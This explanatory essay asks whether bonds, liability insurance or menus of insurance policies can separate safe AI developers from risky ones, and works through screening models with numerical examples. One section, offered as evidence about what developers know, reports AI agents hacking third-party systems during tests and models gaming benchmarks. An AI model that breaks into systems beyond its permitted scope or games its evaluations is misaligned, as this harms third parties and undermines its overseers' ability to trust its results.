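# Can liability bonds or insurance separate safe AI developers from risky ones?

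## What a developer knows that others do not, and how a contract might reveal it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are also the main judges of how dangerous those systems are. Before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, its own staff test it and decide how closely to monitor it. Outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from AI companies.

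One response is to inspect the companies more closely. Another, borrowed from the economics of insurance, is to offer each developer a contract under which somebody pays if its system causes serious harm, and see which terms the developer accepts. Some terms should look more expensive to a company that privately expects harm than to one that expects none. The developer's choice could therefore reveal what it expects, even to someone who has never seen the inside of the company. People usually argue for liability and insurance because they compensate victims and reward care. Whether they can also separate safe developers from risky ones depends largely on whose money the contract puts at risk.

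### Two developers with the same claim

Suppose two developers each publish a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers normally write their own. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one that requires that the system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stay below one in ten million per year. Both developers claim to meet that standard. One narrowly does, but the other has left out test results that put the chance nearer one in a thousand.

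Waiting to see which developers cause a catastrophe does little to reveal which ones are risky. A developer with a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of catastrophe will get through ten years without one about 99 times in 100, so its safety record will probably look identical to a safer developer's for a long while.

Economists call what a developer privately knows about its own risk its *type*, and they usually assume just two types, safe and risky. The developer with the missing test results is the risky type. *Screening* means offering contracts designed so that different types choose differently. A regulator might let every developer choose between frequent inspections and a large deposit that the developer loses if its system causes a catastrophe. If the safe developer chooses the deposit and the risky one chooses the inspections, the regulator can tell them apart, which is called *separation*.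 But if the deposit is only $1 million, the risky developer expects to lose just $1,000 a year on it. It will accept that small loss to avoid inspections, so it posts the deposit too. This is called *pooling*, where both types make the same choice and the regulator learns nothing.

In screening, the party without the information moves first by designing the choice, as the regulator does here, whereas in *signalling* the party with the information acts unprompted, as a used-car dealer does by offering a warranty. A developer that put up a deposit before anyone asked for one would be signalling. Both methods work only if the act costs a risky developer more than it costs a safe one.

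Insurance has its own problem, *adverse selection*, which means that buyers who privately know their risk is higher are keener to buy cover at a given price. Suppose an insurer offers each of the two developers $1 billion of cover without knowing which is which. On average, the safe developer will claim about $100 a year and the risky one $1 million. If the insurer charges both the average of the two, roughly $500,000, the safe developer would have to pay 5,000 times its expected claims, so it declines. The risky developer accepts, and the insurer can expect to pay out twice what it collects in premiums.

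*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, as when a developer buys insurance and then halves its monitoring staff. It arises after the contract is signed, whereas adverse selection concerns who signs it. A contract that handles one of these problems well may not reduce the other.

A developer is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. A company worth $2 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can lose only the $2 billion, so liability for the other $98 billion gives it no further reason to be careful. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gave this as a reason to make insurance compulsory for the developers of the most advanced models. It is also a reason to doubt that such developers would buy much cover voluntarily, since bankruptcy already shields them from most of the liability.

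### Whose money is at stake

Three instruments recur in proposals to make someone pay for AI catastrophes.

A *forfeitable bond* is the developer's own money, which it sets aside in advance and loses if a defined event, called the *trigger*, occurs. It works like a tenant's deposit and, despite the word "bond", involves no loan. Because a third party already holds the cash, the developer cannot escape the loss by going bankrupt, but the most it can lose is the amount it deposited.

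Under *liability insurance*, the developer pays a premium and the insurer pays the developer's victims. Insurers normally assess the customer's risk first, which is called *underwriting*, so they learn some of what they know from questions and inspections rather than from the customer's choice of policy. AI developers already hold some insurance. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect that existing policies, held by developers and by businesses that use AI, will cover most or all of the AI risks seen so far.

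Investors in a *catastrophe bond* hand over the whole sum at the start, earn a high yield paid by the party that wants the protection, and lose their capital if the defined catastrophe happens. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes such bonds as a way for insurers to pass liability on to global capital markets, which hold far more money than the insurance industry. Some writers also hope that the bond's price would show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) doubts this because AI companies know so much more than the rest of the market, so someone would still have to do a costly assessment of the risk before investors could price it.

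Comparing the two imaginary developers shows how differently these instruments affect a company with something to hide. The table assumes a stake of $1 billion, a developer that could otherwise pay for the harm itself, and a trigger that matches the catastrophe in the safety case. It leaves out premiums, yields and the cost of tying up cash.

| Instrument | Who loses the $1 billion | Average yearly effect on the safe developer | Average yearly effect on the risky developer |
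|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeitable bond | The developer | Loses $100 | Loses $1 million |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | Gains $100 of cover | Gains $1 million of cover |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Gains $100 of cover | Gains $1 million of cover |

The first row has the opposite sign from the other two. Posting a bond costs the risky developer ten thousand times as much as the safe one, whereas insurance at any given price is worth ten thousand times as much to the risky developer. So a developer's willingness to bear its own risk is some evidence that it is safe, and its eagerness to pass that risk on is some evidence that it is dangerous. A scheme that treats buying full cover as a sign of safety gets the inference backwards, unless the insurer has found out which developers are safe.

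Neither inference always holds. A safe but cautious company may buy insurance for the same reason that householders insure against fire. A safe start-up may refuse to post a bond because it does not have a billion dollars, while a rich and risky company may consider $1 million a year a minor expense, so the size of the bond matters a great deal. Partial insurance falls between a bond and full insurance, because a customer who accepts a large *retention*, the part of a loss that the insured party pays itself, still bears some of its own risk.

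### Do developers know their own risk?

All of this assumes that developers have private knowledge worth revealing. The most direct evidence that they do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has read internal documents at several developers.

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long assessment of the dangers its models posed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, though they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. However, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its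 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, but it shows that a developer can hold information that changes how outsiders judge one of its safeguards.

Anthropic's public and private reports also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early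 warning threshold. The public cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

Voluntary disclosure can also let a developer hide bad news by staying silent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on terms that let each company approve what non-public evidence appeared and leave without an announcement. A developer with something alarming to hide could have withdrawn and looked to outsiders much like one that had never joined.

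Developers do know things that others do not, but several events of 2026 count against the premise that they know how dangerous their systems are. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent being tested hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and surprised OpenAI's officials. The following month OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

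Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during hacking tests, all built by the same evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company had not known about the January break-in for about seven months, although it had the transcript in its files.

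A less visible failure involved a classifier, an automated filter, related to chemical and biological risks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filter that it had not noticed at the time. If an insurer had asked about the filter during those months, Anthropic would presumably have given an honest but wrong answer.

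A company can overlook particular faults, as in these cases, and still have a fair idea of its overall risk. But the evidence on whether companies know their overall risk is not very reassuring either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The report drew on a staff survey that METR thought told readers little about the level of risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on its own tests of the model, which supplied some of the evidence that Anthropic's report lacked. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

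In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, described a "massive information asymmetry" between AI companies and outside scientists. But Cotra also argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' benchmark results may show only that training taught the models to game the benchmarks.

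Let *p* be the true yearly probability that a developer's system sets off the trigger, and let *q* be the probability that the developer privately believes. A developer deciding whether to post a bond of size *B* expects to lose *q* × *B*, but will actually lose *p* × *B* on average. The contract therefore sorts developers by what they believe about their risk, which is still useful if those beliefs follow the truth even loosely. But a developer whose true risk is one in a thousand, and who sincerely puts it at one in ten million, will post the bond as readily as a developer who really is safe.

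Competition could make this worse. If several developers estimate their risk with some error, the developer most willing to press ahead will tend to be the one that most underestimated its risk. This is a form of the winner's curse, which Trout also hoped compulsory insurance would mitigate.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that Anthropic's *q* is based on better information than an outsider's but is still rather poor. Screening also requires *q* to vary between developers in line with real differences in risk. There is little public evidence on whether it does, because so much of the detailed evidence concerns a single company.

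### Four questions for any such contract

Whether a given contract could separate safe developers from risky ones turns on the answers to four questions.

1. Who loses money when the harm occurs? A developer that stakes its own money reveals something about what it believes. An insurer or investor who stakes money reveals only what outsiders have managed to find out.
2. On what event? The trigger has to be something that a court or an arbiter can recognise, and likely enough to weigh on a decision taken today. Catastrophes are easy to recognise and, one hopes, very unlikely.
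3. Who must already know the risk? If an insurer has to measure a developer's risk before it can set a price, the information comes from the measuring, and the contract merely puts it to use.
4. Could a risky developer profitably imitate a safe one? The risky developer in the example expects to lose $1 million a year on a billion-dollar bond. If passing for safe is worth more to it than that, plus the cost of tying up the money, it will post the bond.

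## A bond that only a safe developer would post

In the earlier comparison, a billion-dollar bond cost the risky developer $1 million a year and the safe one $100. Neither figure included the cost of tying up a billion dollars. At 5% a year, that adds $50 million for each developer, 50 times the risky developer's $1 million. Whether a bond can separate the two depends on how the difference in their risks compares with this shared cost.

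### Which bonds separate the two types

Suppose a regulator offers lighter treatment, such as fewer inspections and quicker approvals, to any developer that deposits a bond of size *B*. This is worth *V* a year to the developer. If the developer's system causes a defined harm during the year, the regulator keeps the bond. If not, the developer can take its money back or leave it for another year. The yearly probability of harm is *pL* for the safe developer and *pH* for the risky one. Each dollar in the bond costs the developer *r* a year, because it could have used the money for something else. Assume for now that both developers know their own risk and care only about average profit.

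On average, the bond costs the safe developer (*pL* + *r*) × *B* a year. It will post the bond if that is no more than *V*. The risky developer's cost is (*pH* + *r*) × *B*, and it will stay away if that is more than *V*. Solving both conditions for *B* gives the range of bonds that only the safe developer will post:

*V* / (*pH* + *r*) < *B* ≤ *V* / (*pL* + *r*)

Below this range both developers post the bond, and above it neither does. Either way, the regulator learns nothing.

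Suppose lighter treatment is worth $500 million a year, capital costs 5%, and the yearly chance of harm is 0.1% for the safe developer and 2% for the risky one. To separate them, the bond has to be between about $7.1 billion and $9.8 billion. An $8.5 billion bond would cost the safe developer about $434 million a year on average and the risky developer $595 million, so only the safe developer would post it.

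The regulator needs rough estimates of all four numbers to choose this bond, but it doesn't need to know which developer is safe and which is risky. It has some room for error, since a bond of $8.5 billion separates the two for any *V* between about $434 million and $595 million.

The formula doesn't include the amount of damage, so a bond sized to separate the developers will often be the wrong size to compensate victims. If the harm were $100 billion, a bond of $8.5 billion would still separate the developers, but it would leave the victims $91.5 billion short. A bond of $100 billion would cover all the harm, but neither developer would post it for a benefit of $500 million a year. For a bond that large to separate them, the regulator would have to offer lighter treatment worth between $5.1 billion and $7 billion a year.

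### Rare harms and expensive capital

A 2% yearly chance is high for a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.001% for the safe developer and 0.1% for the risky one. The risky developer is now 100 times as dangerous as the safe one, up from 20 times, yet the range shrinks to between $9.80 billion and $10.0 billion.

Dividing the top of the range by the bottom shows why. The ratio is (*pH* + *r*) / (*pL* + *r*), which here is 5.1% divided by 5.001%, or about 1.02. It depends mainly on how large the gap between the two probabilities is, in percentage points, compared with the cost of capital. When both probabilities are tiny, the gap is tiny too, however many times riskier one developer is.

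The range is so narrow that a 2% difference between the firms in anything else can hide the difference in safety. If lighter treatment is worth $510 million to the risky developer and $500 million to the safe one, no bond separates them. The same is true if the risky developer can raise money at 4.9% while the safe one pays 5%, because the bond is then slightly cheaper for the risky developer. Real companies' costs of capital differ by much more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a regulator that relied on this bond would mostly learn which developers could raise money cheaply.

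The range narrows in a similar way when investigators can't trace harm to its source. If they could attribute only one harm in five to the developer whose system caused it, each developer in the first pair, with risks of 0.1% and 2%, would lose its bond only a fifth as often. The range would then be $9.3 billion to $10.0 billion. One in five may be optimistic for some AI harms, since a criminal who uses an AI system to plan an attack has good reason to hide that use.

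If tying up capital cost nothing, any bond between $25 billion and $500 billion would separate the first pair. The top of that range would be 20 times the bottom, the same as the ratio of their risks.

| Case (*V* = $500 million) | Bond must exceed | Bond must not exceed | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of 0.1% and 2%, capital at 5% | $7.1 billion | $9.8 billion | 1.37 |
| Risks of 0.001% and 0.1%, capital at 5% | $9.80 billion | $10.0 billion | 1.02 |
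| First case, one harm in five attributed | $9.3 billion | $10.0 billion | 1.08 |
| First case, capital free | $25 billion | $500 billion | 20 |

The cost of capital is so damaging because it is the same for both developers. Posting the $8.5 billion bond costs the safe developer $434 million a year, of which $425 million comes from tying up the money. The risky developer would bear the same $425 million, so that part of the cost doesn't help tell them apart.

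### When the risky developer wants it more, or cannot pay

So far we have assumed that both developers gain equally from lighter treatment. That is doubtful if lighter treatment means fewer inspections, because a company with something to hide gains more from keeping inspectors out. In the first case, the bond no longer separates the two developers once the risky one values lighter treatment about 37% more than the safe one does.

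Suppose being excused from inspections is worth $700 million to the risky developer and still $500 million to the safe one. Deterring the risky developer now takes a bond of more than $10 billion, but the safe developer will not post more than $9.8 billion. If the regulator sets the bond at $9.9 billion, only the risky developer posts it, and the regulator excuses the wrong company from inspections. A tax credit would avoid this problem because it would be worth about the same to both developers, but it would cost public money.

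A lack of money can cause a different kind of mistake, because refusing to post the bond is evidence of risk only if the developer could have afforded it. If the risky developer can't raise $8.5 billion, the regulator will correctly conclude that it is risky, but for the wrong reason. By the same reasoning, the regulator will wrongly conclude that a safe start-up is risky if the start-up can't raise the money either.

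A developer could borrow the money for the bond, but that can ruin the separation. Suppose the risky developer in the first case has $1 billion of its own and borrows the other $7 billion of an $8 billion bond. If the harm occurs, the developer goes bankrupt and the lender loses the $7 billion. Using only its own money, the developer would have had an average cost of $560 million a year and would not have posted the bond. With the loan, its average cost is $400 million a year in capital costs, plus $20 million for the 2% chance of losing its own $1 billion, plus whatever the lender charges for the risk of default.

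A lender that can't tell safe developers from risky ones, and expects equal numbers of each, has to charge about $74 million a year to break even. That brings the risky developer's total cost to about $494 million, so it posts the bond. A safe developer that borrows on the same terms pays about $475 million and posts it too. The risky developer declines to post the bond only if the lender discovers its true risk and charges for it, in which case the lender's investigation separates the two developers, rather than the bond.

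Companies can also make themselves poor on purpose. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (James Boyd, 2001) describes how polluters escape liability by moving assets out of reach or dissolving before anyone can sue. It cites an estimate by Ringleb and Wiggins that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by 20% between 1967 and 1980. A cash bond prevents this kind of escape, but it is less effective if the company financed it with somebody else's money.

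### Confidence passes for safety

A bond separates developers by how risky they believe they are, so its size determines how overconfident a risky developer must be to post it. In the first case, where the bond is $8.5 billion, a developer will post it if it believes its yearly chance of causing harm is below about 0.9%, even if the true chance is 2%. A developer that makes this mistake loses by posting, because the bond actually costs it $595 million a year on average. But it will discover this only when the harm happens, which at 2% a year takes 50 years on average.

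The regulator could demand a larger bond. A developer would post $9.5 billion only if it believed its risk was below about 0.26%, so a bond of that size would keep out a moderately overconfident developer. But it would also keep out a safe developer that cautiously estimates its true risk of 0.1% at 0.3%. If the developers that look hardest for problems also worry most about them, a large bond could exclude some of the companies the regulator most wants to attract.

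Rare harms leave even less room for honest mistakes. In the second case, a developer would post the $9.9 billion bond only if it believed its risk was below about one in 2,000 a year. A risky developer whose true risk is one in 1,000 can reach that belief by underestimating its risk by half. Nothing in the evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that precisely.

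There is also some reason to expect developers to underestimate their own risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds overconfidence, among other distortions, in the frontier AI industry, which it describes as young and full of venture-backed start-ups. A bond does little to correct this, because a developer that thinks its risk is close to zero expects to lose very little even on a large bond.

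Other industries' estimates of their own liabilities aren't encouraging either. Boyd reported a US Environmental Protection Agency study in which 89 of 100 facilities submitted estimates for closing landfills that were too low, by about $450 million in total. A lower estimate let these firms set aside less money, so the study can't show how many were sincerely mistaken. Still, the cost of capping and monitoring a landfill should be far easier to estimate than the chance of an AI catastrophe.

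### The environmental origins of the idea

Economists first developed bonds of this kind for pollution. In the early 1970s, Robert Solow and Edwin Mills separately proposed a "materials-use fee", similar to the deposit on a returnable bottle. A firm would pay the fee on a potentially harmful material and get it back by disposing of the material properly. Solow set the fee at the social cost of returning the material to the environment in the most harmful way possible. A refundable deposit was attractive because regulators often cannot observe dumping, and the deposit makes the firm responsible for showing that it disposed of the material properly.

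Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, extended the idea to activities too new to have a record from which to calculate probabilities. Perrings had in mind surprises like thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause birth defects. For the familiar parts of an activity, the regulator would set the bond at the expected loss. For the unfamiliar parts, it would add the full amount of the worst loss it found believable, as though that loss were certain. For example, a regulator that found a nuclear meltdown believable would include the full cost of one, whatever probability engineers gave it.

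The bond's main purpose was to make firms do research. The regulator would revise the bond as evidence came in, and the firm's yearly cost would be the interest on it. At a 5% interest rate, a study that persuaded the regulator to cut the bond by $1 billion would save the firm $50 million a year, so the firm would have good reason to pay for the study. The regulator would spend the interest on research too. If the bond was still too expensive, the firm would postpone the activity and keep investigating, which Perrings compared to a job seeker who turns down a poor offer and keeps looking.

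A bond that only a safe developer would post differs from the bond Perrings analyzed, which would not reveal a firm's hidden risk. In Perrings's formula for the decision to launch, the bond costs the firm only the interest, which is the same for a safe firm and a risky one. Two firms facing the same bond would therefore make the same choice, and the regulator would have to learn which was riskier from their research. Perrings expected research paid for by firms to understate the harm. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to understate it if its own safety tests could reduce its bond.

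The two purposes also call for conflicting designs. A bond set at the worst believable loss from advanced AI could easily be too large for any developer to post voluntarily. Letting the regulator keep the interest raises the developer's cost of capital, whereas a regulator trying to separate safe developers from risky ones would want to return the interest.

The following year, Costanza and Perrings proposed bonds as an alternative to much existing regulation in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*. They argued that current methods led to legal confrontation and obfuscation, involved government in firms' inner workings, and discouraged long-term solutions. A bond would include uncertainty about environmental damage in the prices firms already respond to.

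### Objections, and how well the replies carry over

Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, pointed out that labour economists had already studied a very similar arrangement, in which a worker posts a bond and forfeits it for shirking. They drew three limits on bonds from that work: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions.

The moral hazard here is on the government's side. White, Doole and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal environmental policy design for mine rehabilitation and pollution*, explain that a regulator has an incentive to seize the bond for revenue even when the firm has kept its side of the agreement. Fear of wrongful seizure acts like an extra cost of capital. If both developers in the first case expect a 1% yearly chance of it, the range of bonds that only the safe developer would post falls to roughly $6.3 billion to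 $8.2 billion. Neither developer would then post the $8.5 billion bond that the safe one would have posted before. It would help to have an arbiter who gains nothing from a forfeiture decide whether the bond is seized.

Governments may also be tempted to set the bond too low. Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don't environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government that wants to maximise its revenue from mining or drilling may reasonably require a bond smaller than the clean-up cost. A government eager for AI investment could have similar reasons to require a small bond. If it set the bond below $7.1 billion in the first case, the risky developer would post it as well.

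The liquidity objection is that bonds tie up working capital and reduce how much a firm can borrow. Govindasamy, in *Environmental pollution control under alternative incentive structures*, considered this a major obstacle to using bonds in farming. The usual reply is that firms needn't deposit cash. Boyd notes that a firm can instead buy a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the regulator, for a fee that is typically a small fraction of the sum guaranteed. The firm must repay whatever the bank pays out, so the bank loses money only if the firm fails to do so.

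This works well for a rich developer, which still bears the loss but has a lower capital cost. In their study of an Australian mineral sands company, White and colleagues assume a yearly charge of 2.5% for a bond, not counting any effect on the company's other borrowing. At that rate, the range in the first case widens to between $11.1 billion and $19.2 billion. In the rare-harm case the range is still very narrow, with the top only 4% above the bottom. But if a forfeiture would bankrupt the developer, a letter of credit has the same weakness as a loan, because the bank stands to lose instead.

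White and colleagues regard the guarantor's exposure as an advantage because it saves the regulator work. The bank or insurer that guarantees the bond assesses the firm's risk, charges accordingly and monitors the firm afterwards. This is plausible for mines, where an engineer can inspect the site and estimate the cost of restoring it. To do the same for an AI developer, a bank would first need to find someone who could estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

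Guarantors can also withdraw from the market. The Congressional Budget Office's *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands* (2003) reported that the supply of bonds for restoring mined and drilled land had shrunk, two years after Boyd argued that markets for financial guarantees adapt to new risks over time.

Boyd also answered complaints about expense by arguing that when a polluter has to pay for damage the public used to pay for, the cost has only moved, and society as a whole is no worse off. This argument is strong for forfeited money but weak for the cost of tying up capital. In the first case, the safe developer expects to forfeit $8.5 million a year, compared with $425 million for tying up capital. A regulator would therefore be imposing a large new cost on safe developers in order to identify them.

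Common-law courts are generally reluctant to enforce a contractual penalty out of all proportion to the interest it protects. A bond sized to separate safe developers from risky ones has no fixed relation to the harm an incident causes. A developer that forfeited $8.5 billion over a $200 million incident would have grounds to challenge the forfeiture in court, unless legislation had already settled the matter.

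In their mining study, White and colleagues proposed combining a yearly tax on damaged land with a bond. The tax was the most efficient policy under most assumptions because it gave the company a continuing reason to repair the land, and the bond protected the public if the company became insolvent. This combination suits mining because the damage accumulates visibly and a regulator can tax it every year, which isn't possible with a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

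Bonds are much more promising for small and frequent AI failures. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard for AI agents that use a customer's money for tasks such as trading or currency exchange. Before the agent receives the money, an underwriter prices the risk and may require the agent's provider to post collateral. The provider gets the collateral back if the job succeeds and forfeits it if a covered failure occurs.

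Suppose that a good agent fails at 1% of its jobs and a bad one at 5%, and that each job ties up the deposit for a day. If capital costs 5% a year, that day costs only about 0.014% of the deposit, so the largest deposit that separates the two agents is nearly five times the smallest. The customer also finds out quickly whether the job went wrong, and there is little doubt about whose agent did it. Even so, Hua and colleagues also have the underwriter price each risk, rather than relying on the deposit alone to separate the agents.

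## Insurance menus that sort customers by how much risk they keep

An insurance policy with a large retention can sort customers much as a bond does, because they still stake some of their own money. An insurer could therefore offer several policies and learn about each customer from how much risk it agrees to keep. The standard model is in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz 1976). Joseph Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics partly for this idea (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences 2001).

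### Why safe customers accept less cover

In the model, insurers compete for customers who differ only in how likely they are to suffer a loss. Each customer knows its own probability, but the insurers don't. Customers dislike risk, and insurers care only about average profit. Each policy fixes both a premium and an amount of cover, and each customer can buy only one policy. The market is in equilibrium when no policy on sale loses money and no insurer could add another without losing money on it.

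Suppose every customer has wealth of 100 and may lose 64 of it, with probability 0.5 for a risky customer and 0.2 for a safe one. Let a customer's satisfaction be the square root of its wealth, a common way to represent dislike of risk. An uninsured safe customer then has an average satisfaction of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, the same as from a guaranteed wealth of 84.64. Its average wealth is 87.20, so it would pay up to 2.56 more than its expected claims to remove the risk.

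If insurers could tell risky customers from safe ones, competition would push premiums down to expected claims. Everyone would buy full cover, with risky customers paying 32 and safe ones paying 12.80. But since insurers can't tell them apart, risky customers would also buy the policy at 12.80, and the insurer would lose 19.20 on average on each of them.

The solution is to keep the low rate but limit how much cover a customer can buy at it. Let *C* be that limit. A customer who buys *C* at the safe rate pays 0.2*C*, so it ends up with 100 − 0.2*C* if there is no loss and 36 + 0.8*C* if there is one. A risky customer can instead buy full cover at its own rate and be certain of 68. It will do so as long as

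0.5 × √(100 − 0.2*C*) + 0.5 × √(36 + 0.8*C*) ≤ √68

The largest *C* that satisfies this is about 9.2, or 14% of the loss. For each possible policy, the table gives the guaranteed wealth that each type of customer would find equally good.

| Policy | Cover | Premium | Worth to safe customer | Worth to risky customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 84.64 | 64.00 |
| Full cover, risky rate | 64 | 32.00 | 68.00 | 68.00 |
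| Partial cover, safe rate | 9.2 | 1.84 | 85.43 | 68.00 |
| Full cover, safe rate (unavailable) | 64 | 12.80 | 87.20 | 87.20 |

The safe customer accepts partial cover because the only full cover on sale costs far more than its risk justifies. The risky customer expects to need the missing cover half the time, so it is willing to pay the higher rate for full cover. At this exact limit it is indifferent between the two policies, but a slightly lower limit would make it prefer full cover. Hidden information leaves the safe customer 1.77 worse off than it would be with full cover at its own rate. The risky customer neither gains nor loses, because it pays the same premium as it would if everyone knew its type.

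The limit works only if insurers know each customer's total cover. Otherwise, a risky customer could buy seven of the small policies from seven insurers and have full cover for about 12.90. Insurers can prevent this by paying only for losses that no other policy covers. In a later version of the model by Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, insurers and customers choose what to disclose. Both types of customer buy the same policy, and risky customers add a second, undisclosed policy. A regulator who saw only the disclosed policies could not tell which customers were risky.

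### When risky customers are few

The two policies are also stable only if enough customers are risky. Suppose only 10% are, so that the average probability of loss is 23%. A rival insurer now offers everyone 36 of cover for 8.50. This offer is worth 85.49 to a safe customer, slightly more than the 85.43 it has now. To a risky customer, it is worth far more than the 68 that customer has now, so everyone switches. The rival pays out an average of 8.28 per customer and makes a small profit.

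But the rival's policy doesn't last either. A second rival can offer 20 of cover for 4.30, which safe customers prefer and risky customers don't. The second rival earns 0.30 on each safe customer, while the first is left with only risky customers and loses 9.50 on each. Someone can always undercut a shared policy in this way, so the market in this example has no equilibrium when fewer than about 13% of customers are risky. If an insurer can sell two policies and use the profit on one to subsidise the other, the threshold rises to about 18%.

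This is a problem for AI if most developers are safe, as one would hope. Economists have proposed several solutions, which rest on different assumptions about how insurers react to one another.

Charles Wilson assumed that insurers foresee their rivals withdrawing any policy that starts to lose money. In the example, once the first rival withdrew its policy, its risky customers would move to the second rival's, which would then lose 0.30 per customer on average. The second rival would foresee this and stay out, so the two types would pool in a policy much like the first rival's. John Riley assumed instead that insurers expect rivals to respond with new policies. The first rival would then foresee another insurer luring away its safe customers, so it would never make its offer. The original two policies would survive, and the types would separate.

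Hajime Miyazaki and Michael Spence combined Wilson's kind of foresight with menus in which one policy subsidises another. In the example, safe customers would get about 32 of cover for 7.40, and risky customers would get full cover for 24, which is 8 less than their expected claims. The two types choose different policies, but the safe customers pay for the risky customers' discount. If a regulator approved such a menu for AI, it would learn which developers were risky, but safe developers would have to subsidise them.

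Chiappori (1999), in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, observed that economists had not agreed on which definition of equilibrium to use. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought that the kind of foresight Wilson assumed suited markets with one or a few insurers better than competitive ones. Few insurers are likely to cover catastrophic AI risk, so pooling is a real possibility even if developers know their own risk perfectly.

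### Large companies, and companies that can't pay

The menu separates customers only because they dislike risk. To pass as safe, a risky customer has to give up most of its cover, which deters it only if it values that cover at more than the average payout. Rothschild and Stiglitz argued, with insurers in mind, that a company whose shareholders hold diversified portfolios should simply maximise its expected profit. The same argument applies to a large AI developer.

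A company like that would choose almost any cover at the safe rate over full cover at its own rate. To prevent this, insurers have to shrink the safe policy nearly to nothing. If wealth in the example rises from 100 to 10,000 and the possible loss stays at 64, the most cover a safe customer can buy at the safe rate falls from 9.2 to about 0.09. Insurance is also worth so little to such a company that if insurers added 0.2% to the fair premium for full cover, neither type would buy any, and insurers couldn't tell the two apart by their choices.

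Large companies do buy insurance, sometimes because a lender or customer requires it, or because a sudden loss would disrupt their plans. These reasons have little to do with how risky a company is, so they make its choice of policy harder to interpret.

A judgment-proof developer has a different reason to refuse cover, because bankruptcy already limits its losses to what it is worth. The developer from earlier is worth $2 billion and might cause $100 billion of harm. If its yearly chance of doing so is 2%, the fair premium for full cover is $2 billion a year, the company's entire worth, but the cover would save it an average of only $40 million a year. A safe developer of the same size, with a yearly chance of 0.1%, would also refuse, because it would pay $100 million a year to save an average of $2 million.

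Partial cover is even less attractive to the owners. If the developer bought $14 billion of cover, its victims would still have $86 billion of unpaid claims and would take the whole company. The cover wouldn't save the owners anything until it exceeded $98 billion. In the original model, the safe customer accepts a little cover because a little is better than none, but that isn't true for a company facing a loss far larger than its assets.

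Insurers may also be unwilling to sell cover at a price close to expected claims. Rothschild and Stiglitz limited their model to risks that an insurer can spread over many customers, and gave nuclear war, floods and plagues as examples of risks it can't. An AI failure that struck thousands of policyholders at once would be another. Insurers would want a much higher premium for such a risk, which would drive away safe developers that could otherwise afford to insure.

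The model also assumes that customers don't mind revealing that they are risky. There, a risky customer only pays its own fair premium. An AI developer might also lose investors or face more inspections, which gives it an extra reason to choose the safe developer's policy. Insurers could respond by offering even less cover at the safe rate, but only until the cover reaches zero. In the original example, a risky customer would go without insurance if looking safe was worth more than about 3.8 to it. For the company with wealth of 10,000, the figure is about 0.03.

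A bond can deter imitation more strongly than an insurance menu because the developer forfeits money on top of any loss it already bears. This makes a bond a much better test for a rich company that cares only about average profit, although it has the capital costs already described.

### What compulsory cover does to the choice

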